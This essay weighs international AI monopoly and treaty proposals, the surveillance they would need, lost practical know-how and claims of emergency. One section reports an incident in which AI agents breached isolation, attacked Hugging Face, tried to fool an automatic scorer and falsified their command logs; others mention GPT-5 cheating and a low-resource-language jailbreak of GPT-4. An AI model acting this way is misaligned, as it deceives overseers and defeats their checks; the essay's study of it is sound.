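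The drafters accepted this because they thought the models of 2025 were not catastrophically dangerous. For existing models, they would limit only further training, capping it at 10^23 FLOP. Public models have become much more capable since then, so that judgement should be rechecked before anyone signs such a treaty. If a model did prove dangerous, ordering people to delete it would not be enough, because Barnett knows of no way to prove that every copy is gone. A plan based on monitoring training runs therefore has to take effect before a dangerous model exists.

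### From counting chips to watching people

Monitoring shifts from machines to people in two cases. The first is when clusters of fewer than about a thousand chips matter, because inspectors need informers to find clusters that small. The second is when a treaty restricts research, because researchers can work on a whiteboard.

The draft agreement would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it on scattered clusters, and more efficient chips. Countries could not let anyone teach or publish the prohibited parts of this research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Research on medical diagnosis, climate models and other specific uses could continue.

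*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers stronger methods. Intelligence agencies could question researchers and the people close to them, and search financial records for chip rentals. They could also use lie detectors, or set up fake secret projects to see who agrees to join. According to the paper, governments might want such methods because research needs relatively few chips and nothing else about it is easy to see from outside.

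How many people this would affect depends on who counts as an AI researcher. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Suppose officials screen the 70,000, and 50 of them are working on secret projects. If the screening catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, officials will have flagged 45 offenders and about 3,500 innocent people. The 50, 90% and 5% are invented, but any search for a few offenders in a large group has this problem. Honest researchers might also avoid permitted topics that could attract suspicion, including some that could be useful for safety.

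The drafters write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it here because the alternative could be worse. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually be enough to build dangerous AI, and the drafters say monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. Watching some tens of thousands of specialists would intrude much less than watching everyone who owns a computer. This is a good argument if the research limits work. But the treaty has no expiry date, and if the limits only slow progress, people could end up with both kinds of surveillance.

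As Barnett points out, the restrictions would also be less effective once AI systems could do the research, because a country could make progress without recruiting human experts. Inspectors would then have to know what people were asking their AI systems to do. Many companies already check conversations for signs that a user is trying to make a biological weapon. Checking for AI research would be harder, since programmers ask for help with similar code every day. It would also expose a great deal of private work to officials.

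### Watching everyone

Bostrom examined the most extreme version of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably solve global problems together or stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and people's motives vary so much that somebody would use the technology.

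Leaving that condition would take extremely effective policing and some way for the world to act together. Bostrom imagined a "freedom tag", a device with cameras that everyone would wear around the neck. AI would examine the recordings and alert officials to anything suspicious. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, wrote that Bostrom had suggested people adopt the tag, but he told the paper that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it only identifies what a general ability to survive black balls would require. A critic made a similar mistake in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*. After a reader objected, the critic conceded that Bostrom had offered one reason for surveillance, not an overall recommendation.

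That reason is only as strong as the chance that the urn contains a black ball, and it has to be weighed against the danger of a permanent tyranny in which everyone wears a camera around their neck. AI would be a black ball if one person with an ordinary computer could train a system able to kill billions. If *k* stays at 10, the formula puts a run on a single H100 less than five years away, but it doesn't show whether the resulting system would be that dangerous, or whether other people's AI could defend against it. In Scott's terms, a world of freedom tags would be as legible as a society can be. MIRI's drafters want to stop long before anyone has a reason to build such a world.

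### What nuclear inspections show

Supporters of a treaty can point out that countries already monitor one dangerous technology without watching everybody. The draft agreement cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with inspectors, over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites despite deep distrust. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center helped keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, so that fewer would be tempted to sell their knowledge. Paying researchers to do other work is much less intrusive than setting traps for them.

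Like uranium, chips come from a few facilities, and large projects need many of them. This is good evidence that governments could monitor big data centres without becoming police states. Barnett recommends starting now by registering chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power over the internet. He argues that nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, and that these steps are a small burden compared with a ban. They also leave governments free to decide later that a ban is unnecessary.

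But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall tenfold every year, so an inspection system that was narrow at the start could stay narrow for decades. A system for AI has to expand or it will miss more. Negotiators have sometimes accepted such gaps. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because countries had trouble detecting them. An AI treaty could similarly ban only the training runs that inspectors can see, but at a *k* of 10, within a few years it would no longer prevent the training of models as capable as today's most advanced ones.

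Nuclear treaties have also survived failures that an AI ban might not. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and tested one. MIRI's drafters think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so they would consider even one such failure unacceptable. People who share that belief will find it hard to stop at narrow monitoring, because the chance that they have missed a cluster is always a reason to look further.

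### How much each plan would have to see

The table supplies the legibility scores left out of the earlier comparisons.

| Plan | What it has to find | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Clusters above 16 H100s, large and medium training runs, forbidden research | High for chips, middling for researchers, low for most other people at first |
| MAGIC | Training runs above a limit that falls over time | Middling at first, rising as the limit falls; high for its own staff |
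| Intelsat for AGI | Runs above 10^27 FLOP, and AI that could automate AI research | Middling at first, rising as training gets cheaper |
| *AI 2040* | Anyone moving faster than the agreed pace | Middling at first, rising as training gets cheaper |
| Forcible pivotal act | Every dangerous project, then every later attempt | Middling if one act is enough, high if it becomes permanent policing |
| Pivotal process | Rogue AI on equipment with shutdown devices | Middling if only data centres have them, high if every computer does |
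| Singleton | Secret AI projects anywhere, indefinitely | High once small clusters are enough |
| National or allied project | Foreign rivals, mainly through spying | Low at home unless it bans competitors |
| CERN for AI (European version) | Nobody outside the project | Low |
| US policy, December 2026 | Leading companies' models | Low |

MIRI's draft scores high for chips because some owners would have to move them into larger buildings where inspectors could count them. Tanzania's government moved families into villages partly for the same reason. But the draft's high score is much less alarming than Tanzania's, because the owners could keep using their chips remotely, while the villagers lost their homes and fields.

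MIRI's draft has an important advantage over the monopolies. It would restrict the research that makes small clusters dangerous, so its inspectors might not have to keep expanding their search. A monopoly would keep improving its methods, and each method that leaked could make hundreds of previously harmless clusters worth inspecting. *AI 2040* would publish its research, so everyone would learn the new methods at the same time. The monopolies can therefore start with less surveillance of outside researchers than MIRI proposes but end up needing more surveillance of everyone else.

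## Checking what practical knowledge a monopoly would lose

The planners Scott describes ignored mētis, the unwritten practical knowledge that inspectors cannot count the way they count chips. A monopoly on advanced AI would repeat the planners' mistake only if AI depends on such knowledge and the monopoly shuts out the people who have it.

Engineers have some of the practical knowledge about AI, such as how to get a huge training run to finish and produce a good model. Users, outside testers and security researchers learn how finished models fail. Nurses, lawyers and tax inspectors who work with AI learn how it behaves in their own trade and country. A monopoly could hire most of the engineers but not everyone who uses AI.

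### What bomb designers could not write down

The closest precedent for know-how inside a secret technical project comes from nuclear weapons. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories for a 1995 paper, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. By then American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines for predicting how a bomb would explode. They still considered a prediction pretty good if the actual explosive energy was within 25% of it, and they relied on their own judgement about which parts of a program to trust. One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic".

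New designers learned by working beside experienced ones and took about five years to become useful. Senior colleagues reviewed every design before production, so the judgement belonged to a group as much as to any one person. The groups were small, and one interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

Countries that tried to copy a bomb found that documents were not enough. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet team still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. When the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he wanted so many, and he ended up needing many times that number. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from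 memory, but the British still needed five years and had to change the design.

MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons for caution about this evidence. Each country also had to make its own plutonium or uranium, so the dates do not show how long the design work alone would have taken. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to emphasise skills they could learn only through testing. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had, which suggests that unwritten knowledge mattered less for that step.

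### The craft of training

A stolen AI model takes less know-how to use than a stolen bomb design because computers copy software exactly. Khariton's team had Fuchs's diagram but still had to learn how to cast explosives. A thief with a model's weights already has a working model and would need know-how mainly to train the next one.

Some of that know-how can be learned only by training large models. In 2022, Google's engineers reported about twenty sudden jumps in the error of a language model called PaLM during training, some of them late in the run. Smaller versions had not had these jumps. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data. The data itself apparently did not cause the jumps, because the same batches produced none when the engineers tried them on an earlier copy of the model.

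But Google published the remedy, and anyone could then follow it. People keep turning knowledge of how to train models into recipes and then into software, even if Farrell and Shalizi may be right to compare training to alchemy. Nuclear technology went through something similar. Iraq bought specialised furnaces, presses and computer programs for its bomb project, though by 1991 it still had no finished design, partly because it lacked skilled people.

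AI systems may even learn the craft themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that AI's help with research probably explained most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. If that continues, a monopoly could run thousands of copies of its best AI researcher and would lose much less when human teams broke up. Training craft is probably the easiest of the three kinds of knowledge for a monopoly to keep.

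### What outsiders find

Knowledge of failures is harder to collect in one place, because much of it comes from people who try things the developer did not think of. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found none of OpenAI's models seriously misaligned, but three of the four were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests for made-up facts. They also resisted attempts to get around their safeguards less well than two of OpenAI's models did.

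This is only weak evidence that a rival sees what a developer misses. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results generally matched its own research priorities, though some scenarios were new to it, such as tests of how a model behaves when it could report wrongdoing. But a company has a reason to say it was already working on the problems a rival points out, so the exercise may have been more useful than OpenAI's account suggests.

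The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is better evidence. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills, and OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

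OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The outside researchers found instead that most of the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company could therefore protect the answers perfectly and still have agents that want to deceive the scorer. Some agents had also learned to make their records show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries, though Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes the ones the researchers saw as trials that were easy to notice.

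OpenAI was still investigating at the time, so nobody can show that it would have missed any of this. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's own 37-page report appeared on the same day as the outsiders' 91 pages and drew partly on their work.

The researchers had to learn on the job too. They first thought PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in the agents' plans, and they learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They had so much to read that they left most of it to AI systems, which also made mistakes. A comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the report's LessWrong page, quotes a footnote about one AI reader that did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive, a problem that a person had to notice.

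A simple model shows why the number of testers matters less than how differently they think. Suppose each of *n* teams has a chance *m* of missing a fault. With probability *c* they all share the same methods and so miss or catch it together, and otherwise their mistakes are independent. The chance that every team misses the fault is:

*c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *m*^*n*

If each of three teams has a 30% chance of missing the fault, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7% when *c* is 0, about 16% when *c* is 0.5, and 30% when *c* is 1. In the last case the second and third teams add nothing. These figures are invented, but MacKenzie notes in an essay on computer accidents that programmers who work separately do sometimes make equivalent logical errors. A monopoly could employ as many testers as the rest of the world combined and still have a high *c*, because the testers would have the same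 training, tools and managers.

### What users learn at work

In the same essay, MacKenzie counted at most about 2,000 deaths worldwide in computer-related accidents up to the early 1990s. Far more of these deaths came from how people and computers interacted than from software errors. He quotes a rule of thumb that software seldom works well until it has failed repeatedly in real use.

A failure in the 1991 Gulf War came from both a software error and a wrong assumption about how soldiers would use the system. The American Patriot air-defence system had a tiny error in how it represented time, which grew while the system was running. Its designers had expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours in one place. Israeli users noticed that it became less accurate after eight hours and told the Americans. On 25 February, a battery in Saudi Arabia that had been running for about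 100 hours failed to track an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day.

A model that answers almost any question in almost any language can surprise its makers in many more ways than the Patriot's ordinary software could. In 2023 three researchers at Brown University, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, translated harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 is an old model and developers have had time to correct this fault, but someone first had to think of testing it in these languages.

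Local knowledge also includes what an organisation does with an AI's answers. The tax department that Bullock and colleagues describe had a system that correctly identified fake firms, but officials had no clear procedure for acting on its results. A laboratory could not have found that fault by testing the model.

A monopoly could keep all of this knowledge by releasing its models and listening to complaints. Intelsat for AGI, for example, would sell access to many countries. But people can report faults only in models they are allowed to use, and a cautious monopoly would keep the most dangerous models to itself.

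### Why the loss might be small, or welcome

A defender of a monopoly can reply that a few companies already hold most of the training craft, and that a project could hire their staff, as Intelsat for AGI would. This is partly right, but hiring them might still break up the groups in which they had learned to judge one another's work. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but its first two bombs failed, the first so badly that the tower holding it was still standing afterwards. Livermore was trying a new kind of core, so inexperience was probably only part of the reason.

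A merged project could also bring together secrets that competitors keep from each other. Los Alamos offers some support for this. Its physicists struggled at first to understand how a shell of explosives would compress plutonium, and their work was too mathematical. Most of the simple intuitions that gave them a real understanding reportedly came from talking with Geoffrey Taylor, a British visitor with immense experience in the physics of fluids. Rival companies would be unlikely to lend each other such a person.

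How much a merger would gain depends on how different the companies' secrets are, which outsiders can't easily judge. It also depends on whether researchers can talk freely after the merger. MAGIC would let each scientist know only part of the work. This would limit conversations and apprenticeships, which is how bomb designers passed on their judgement. MAGIC could therefore hold all the secrets while each scientist knew only a few of them. Companies can also share some knowledge without merging, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their tests.

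The most radical reply is that losing know-how would be good. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped for this with nuclear weapons. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they challenged the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. If the people with the skills died without training successors, their knowledge would be lost, and later generations would have to do something like inventing the bomb again. People who want to halt AI development could hope for the same result, because every year without frontier training runs would leave fewer people able to start one in secret.

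This would be much harder with AI. MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined a break of perhaps two generations, and they conceded that merely knowing a bomb is possible makes it easier to build one again. AI developers would also have working models, published methods and software to start from. Unlike a halt, a monopoly would also preserve practical knowledge in the one place where AI development was still legal.

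A long pause could cause a different problem for a monopoly. American designers were nervous about a permanent test ban because they would have to certify old weapons with computer programs and without fresh experience. If MAGIC stopped for years to wait for a safety breakthrough, its staff might similarly forget which of their safety tests had proved misleading. The pause of a few months that MacAskill has in mind would do little harm of this kind.

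The argument for losing know-how applies best to skill in training models, because a disaster is less likely to start when fewer people can build a dangerous system. Knowledge of failures is usually worth spreading, since it helps people notice trouble. But the two kinds of knowledge overlap, because someone who knows how to get around a model's safeguards can repair them or abuse them, and outside testers often have to learn how a model was trained. METR's researchers, for example, went back to OpenAI partly to ask how its staff had assembled the data.

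### Ways to keep dispersed knowledge

A monopoly could hire several firms instead of one. Each would keep its own teams, habits and internal critics, which would lower *c* in the model above. The American weapons programme did this for decades with Los Alamos and Livermore, whose staff disliked each other enough to look hard for mistakes. But competing contractors would leave less time to slow down and make the weights harder to protect, weakening two of the advantages MacAskill wants from a monopoly in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. They would also still be insiders, so they would not replace the knowledge of users.

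Outside testers could supply more of the missing practical knowledge if they had a right to test models and didn't depend on developers inviting them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a pre-release check of GPT-5 in which METR detected many cases of the model cheating, partly because it could have an AI review the model's reasoning. Testers can also improve a developer's methods. METR reviewed how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models for dangerous abilities, and published its recommendations along with OpenAI's response.

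The Hugging Face investigation shows how the terms can limit what outside researchers examine and publish. OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could examine, and Greenblatt lists important questions that the agreement left out, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the break-in had spread. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that every redaction important to the conclusions is noted there. METR's researchers admit that they made some decisions about wording knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

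A monopoly would make that pressure worse. METR can point out that one company gives it better access than another, and it can keep working if one company shuts it out. With only one developer, testers who lost its goodwill would have nothing left to test. A founding treaty would therefore need to let testers choose what to examine, query the models involved and publish faults without the project's permission, except for details that would help an attacker. One commenter on the investigation wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

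Aviation is also a good model for collecting smaller failures. MacKenzie praises its reporting system, which lets people report problems confidentially and without fear of blame. He also argues that separate regulators for medicine, factories and aircraft miss the faults that computers cause in all three. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* treats knowledge and evaluation as resources that a community can govern. Copying a list of known faults costs almost nothing, but somebody has to check it and keep it up to date. If hospitals and users paid for that work together, the monopoly could not end it by cutting a budget.

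The third option is to restrict less. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues that an international project should have a monopoly only on very large training runs aimed at AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or create something like an engineered pathogen. He considers automated AI research the most worrying of these. Governments would also subsidise helpful abilities, such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides.

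MacAskill describes two ways to enforce this. Governments could require a permit for every large training run, as the Intelsat draft treaty would, or they could just make the forbidden abilities illegal. He thinks permits are more restrictive and a prohibition alone is riskier. Either way, only a handful of companies could afford such runs, so inspectors could audit each model several times during training or even work inside the company. He admits that nobody can define the forbidden abilities precisely, but points out that financial fraud is illegal although no law lists every form of it.

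His reasons are about safety, racing and winning over industry, not mētis. But the proposal would also preserve a lot of mētis, because firms outside the project could keep training large models, and doctors and teachers could keep finding out what those models get wrong.

The main difficulty is that AI research consists largely of programming and running experiments. A model that can write excellent software for a hospital can probably write training code too. A strict rule might therefore take away one of the most useful abilities, while a lax one might forbid very little. MacAskill worries that other people could modify a permitted model to give it forbidden abilities, and Forethought notes that he is unsure whether the idea is technically feasible.

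Even under a rule that worked, outsiders would learn least about research-automating systems, because only the project could build them. If MacAskill is right that those systems are the most dangerous, outside testing rights would matter more under his proposal than under a looser policy.

| Arrangement | Training craft | Knowledge of failures | Knowledge from trades and countries |
|---|---|---|---|
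| MAGIC | Kept inside, but secrecy limits who can learn it | Mostly what its own staff find | Kept for narrow systems, delayed for the most advanced |
| Intelsat for AGI | Kept by its contractors, and partly by firms with permits | Good for models it sells, poor for those it holds back | Kept for models it sells |
| Prohibition on research-automating AI only, with outside testing rights | Kept by many firms, except for the forbidden abilities | Good, if testers can also examine the project's own systems | Mostly kept, unless the rule also removes ordinary programming |

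The last arrangement would lower the score for bypassed knowledge more than the score for bypassed consent. A Kenyan hospital could report that a model gives bad advice in Swahili, and the project might fix the model within a week, but Kenya would still have no vote on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

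## Checking the claim of emergency

A supporter of an AI monopoly can accept all these drawbacks and still argue that there is no time for anything gentler. Scott gave reasons both to distrust this argument and to take it seriously. War, revolution and economic collapse tended to produce two of his four elements. But although he advised planners to prefer steps they can undo, he wrote in a note to his conclusion that they could waive this rule "if catastrophe seems imminent and quick decisions are essential".

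Scott's exception applies only to his rule about reversible steps, so it does not excuse planners from consulting people who know the work or from answering to a parliament. It also has two conditions, and some of the AI plans may meet only one. A pivotal act would be a quick decision, but an international monopoly needs a treaty and extensive construction, and governments that have time for those also have some time to test their ideas. A defender of the monopoly could reply that governments must decide early because construction takes so long.

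Justifying an irreversible step because the alternatives seem catastrophic is risky. The planners in Scott's account often got their powers when every other way of organising society had failed or looked hopeless, so the appearance of catastrophe can also help to produce the kind of disaster he described.

### How a threat becomes an emergency

Securitization theory explains how the appearance of an emergency gains political force. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, of the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, developed the theory in the 1990s, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), and set it out in a 1998 book with Jaap de Wilde. Someone with authority, such as a minister or a famous scientist, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value. If the audience accepts this, it will tolerate measures it would normally refuse, such as secrecy or action outside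 the usual legal limits.

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) apply securitization theory to the United States. They stress that a successful securitization shows only that the speaker was persuasive. People can raise a true alarm in the same way as a false one, so the theory cannot show that AI is safe.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 texts by officials, technical experts and journalists, and found two ways of talking about danger. Some writers named an adversary and called for urgent, exceptional measures. Others described risks that officials could manage through ordinary regulation. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentioned China 696 times, and about 11% of its coded passages concerned militarization and 3% regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were about 2%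 and 20%. Some of this difference is unsurprising because an executive order consists largely of instructions to agencies, and word counts don't measure what any audience accepted. But the comparison shows that two officials can both call AI dangerous and want very different powers.

It also matters whose survival is supposed to be at stake. Many scientists speak of a threat to humanity, while Aschenbrenner wrote of a threat to the free world from rivals such as China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite research by the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that past attempts to treat a danger as a threat to everybody failed mainly because the great powers put their own security first. People who raise an alarm on behalf of humanity may therefore end up helping to justify a national race. But national security can also motivate restraint, as when countries gave up their biological weapons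 programmes and then negotiated a treaty against such weapons.

The members of a team planning a secret pivotal act would decide for themselves that there was an emergency. They would not need to persuade anyone else, and nobody outside the team could reject the claim before they acted.

### Evidence that time is short

The most important recent evidence for urgency is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

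Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index combining many benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase in speed, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate on the main estimate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), but only to about 1.3 times on the estimate that includes other developers.

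METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

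Outsiders cannot check the central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. People who use AI at work can also misjudge how much it helps. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, though they believed it was making them faster. The new estimate is less prone to this mistake because it relies heavily on benchmark scores. The tools have also improved a great deal since the experiment.

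Other measurements also show fast progress. METR estimates the length of the programming tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Understanding AI reports about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, less than a year away. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30% this year.

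AI progress can double in pace without becoming an intelligence explosion. Three years at twice the old rate would bring six years' worth of progress, but if the rate doubled every year, to 2, 4 and then 8 times the old one, three years would bring 14 years' worth. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study published by METR, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months. A single estimate cannot show whether the pace is steady or still rising, so METR would have to repeat the measurement.

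Fast progress does not by itself make a catastrophe likely either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but also considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

### The case against an emergency

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) against treating superintelligence as an imminent danger. They expect AI to transform society over decades. They think organisations will not let AI make important decisions until it has proved reliable at less important ones, so a system that badly misread its instructions would fail early and its makers would redesign it.

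The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample to part of this argument, because OpenAI's agents carried it out before any customer had given them an important job. But the attack also revealed the problem while people could still study and correct it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements all but ruled out an impact. This is a reason for governments to pay for research before they do anything drastic. The reason is weaker the more the danger grows during the research, which was not a problem with the asteroid.

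Narayanan's later *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. Replying to a chart of Anthropic's progress in automating its work, Narayanan argues that a company can automate tasks without automating the whole research process or making faster progress. He writes that many software teams have already handed nearly all their coding to AI, but the benefits to users remain unclear. People still have to do the work that nobody can specify, he says, and he welcomes this bottleneck because it helps them stay in control. He accepts that full recursive self-improvement could remove that control, and suggests that such self-improvement is a better target for regulation than compute thresholds.

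METR's findings partly support both sides. Automation seems to have sped up progress on benchmarks at Anthropic, but people still do the most important parts of the work. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that the usual claims about superintelligence combine a claim about the direction of change with claims about its speed and scale. Narayanan and the people who fear an intelligence explosion now agree that a closed loop would be dangerous, and disagree mainly about how near it is and how suddenly it would change things.

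Even a real danger might not justify emergency powers. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before they have done harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government through emergency declarations or executive orders. A pivotal act would do all three. MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would do the first two, but could avoid the third if legislatures approved their treaties.

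Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, for example by helping hospitals fix weaknesses in their software. They point out that the American government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption. The case shows that a government can overestimate a danger and can correct the mistake if courts keep their power to overrule the government.

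### A break-even calculation

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without drastic action, *e* the share of that risk the action removes, and *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens. Let *C* be the harm the action itself does, including any chance that its leaders abuse their power. The action pays if:

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

People who argue from emergency mostly argue about *p* and *L*, saying that disaster is likely and would be enormous. Scott's pattern is evidence about *e* and *C*. It suggests that planners who ignore practical knowledge will achieve less than they expect, and that planners nobody can stop will do more damage. All the figures in this table are invented, and *L* is set at 100.

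| Case | *p* | *e* | *C* | Benefit, *p* × *e* × *L* | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious danger, sound plan | 20% | 50% | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Slight danger, sound plan | 2% | 50% | 5 | 1 | No |
| Serious danger, plan with Scott's faults | 20% | 10% | 15 | 2 | No |
| Near-certain danger, plan with Scott's faults | 95% | 10% | 15 | 9.5 | No |
| Near-certain danger, weak but less harmful plan | 95% | 10% | 5 | 9.5 | Yes |

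The plan is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C* / (*e* × *L*). For the sound plan this threshold is 10%. For the plan with Scott's faults it is 150%, so no amount of evidence about the danger could justify that plan. But a plan can resemble Tanzania's villages and still pass this test, because even a weak plan can be worthwhile if the danger is great enough and the plan does little harm. If a plan provokes a more dangerous race, as Critch feared, *e* is negative and a higher *p* makes the plan look worse.

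People who care about future generations may set *L* much higher. If *L* is 10,000, the threshold for the plan with Scott's faults falls from 150% to 1.5%. But they must also count the plan's harm to future generations. If the plan has a 3% chance of creating a permanent tyranny that destroys half the value of the same future, that adds 150 to *C* and raises the threshold to 16.5%.

An emergency can also raise both sides of the formula. Suppose that in calm times *p* is 5%, *e* is 50% and *C* is only 2, because courts and voters can restrain the planners. The benefit is 2.5, which is more than *C*, so the plan is worth carrying out. A crisis then raises *p* to 20%, but the courts defer to the government, few people dare to object, and *C* rises to 12. The benefit is now 10, which is less than *C*, so the plan is no longer worth carrying out even though the danger is four times as great. Scott's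 account of war and revolution gives a reason to expect *C* to rise this way. It may rise less if the courts and the press keep working, as they did in some of the democracies that planned their war economies.

A plan that beats doing nothing may still be worse than a milder one. Suppose resilience measures would remove 35% of the risk and have a *C* of 1. With *p* at 20%, their net gain is 6, compared with 5 for the drastic but sound plan in the table. The drastic plan is better only when *p* exceeds about 27%.

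Narayanan and Kapoor object to such calculations. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of similar crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a precise model of them. Forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude, and people are even unsure whether some policies would raise or lower the risk. This is a strong objection to using a single value of *p* to justify a monopoly. The formula is still useful for working out what a supporter has to believe and noticing when someone arguing about the danger leaves out the plan's own harm. With a threshold of 10%, someone who puts *p* at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% will disagree about the plan even if they agree about everything else.

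### Four practical checks

**Who declares the emergency?** The people who declare an emergency should not be the only ones who can see the evidence for it, or the ones who gain new powers from it. METR's assessment partly meets this standard, because METR is not part of Anthropic and took no payment for the work. But Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see, and METR worried about losing future access, as it had in the Hugging Face investigation. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that legislators could examine the hidden evidence without the company's permission.

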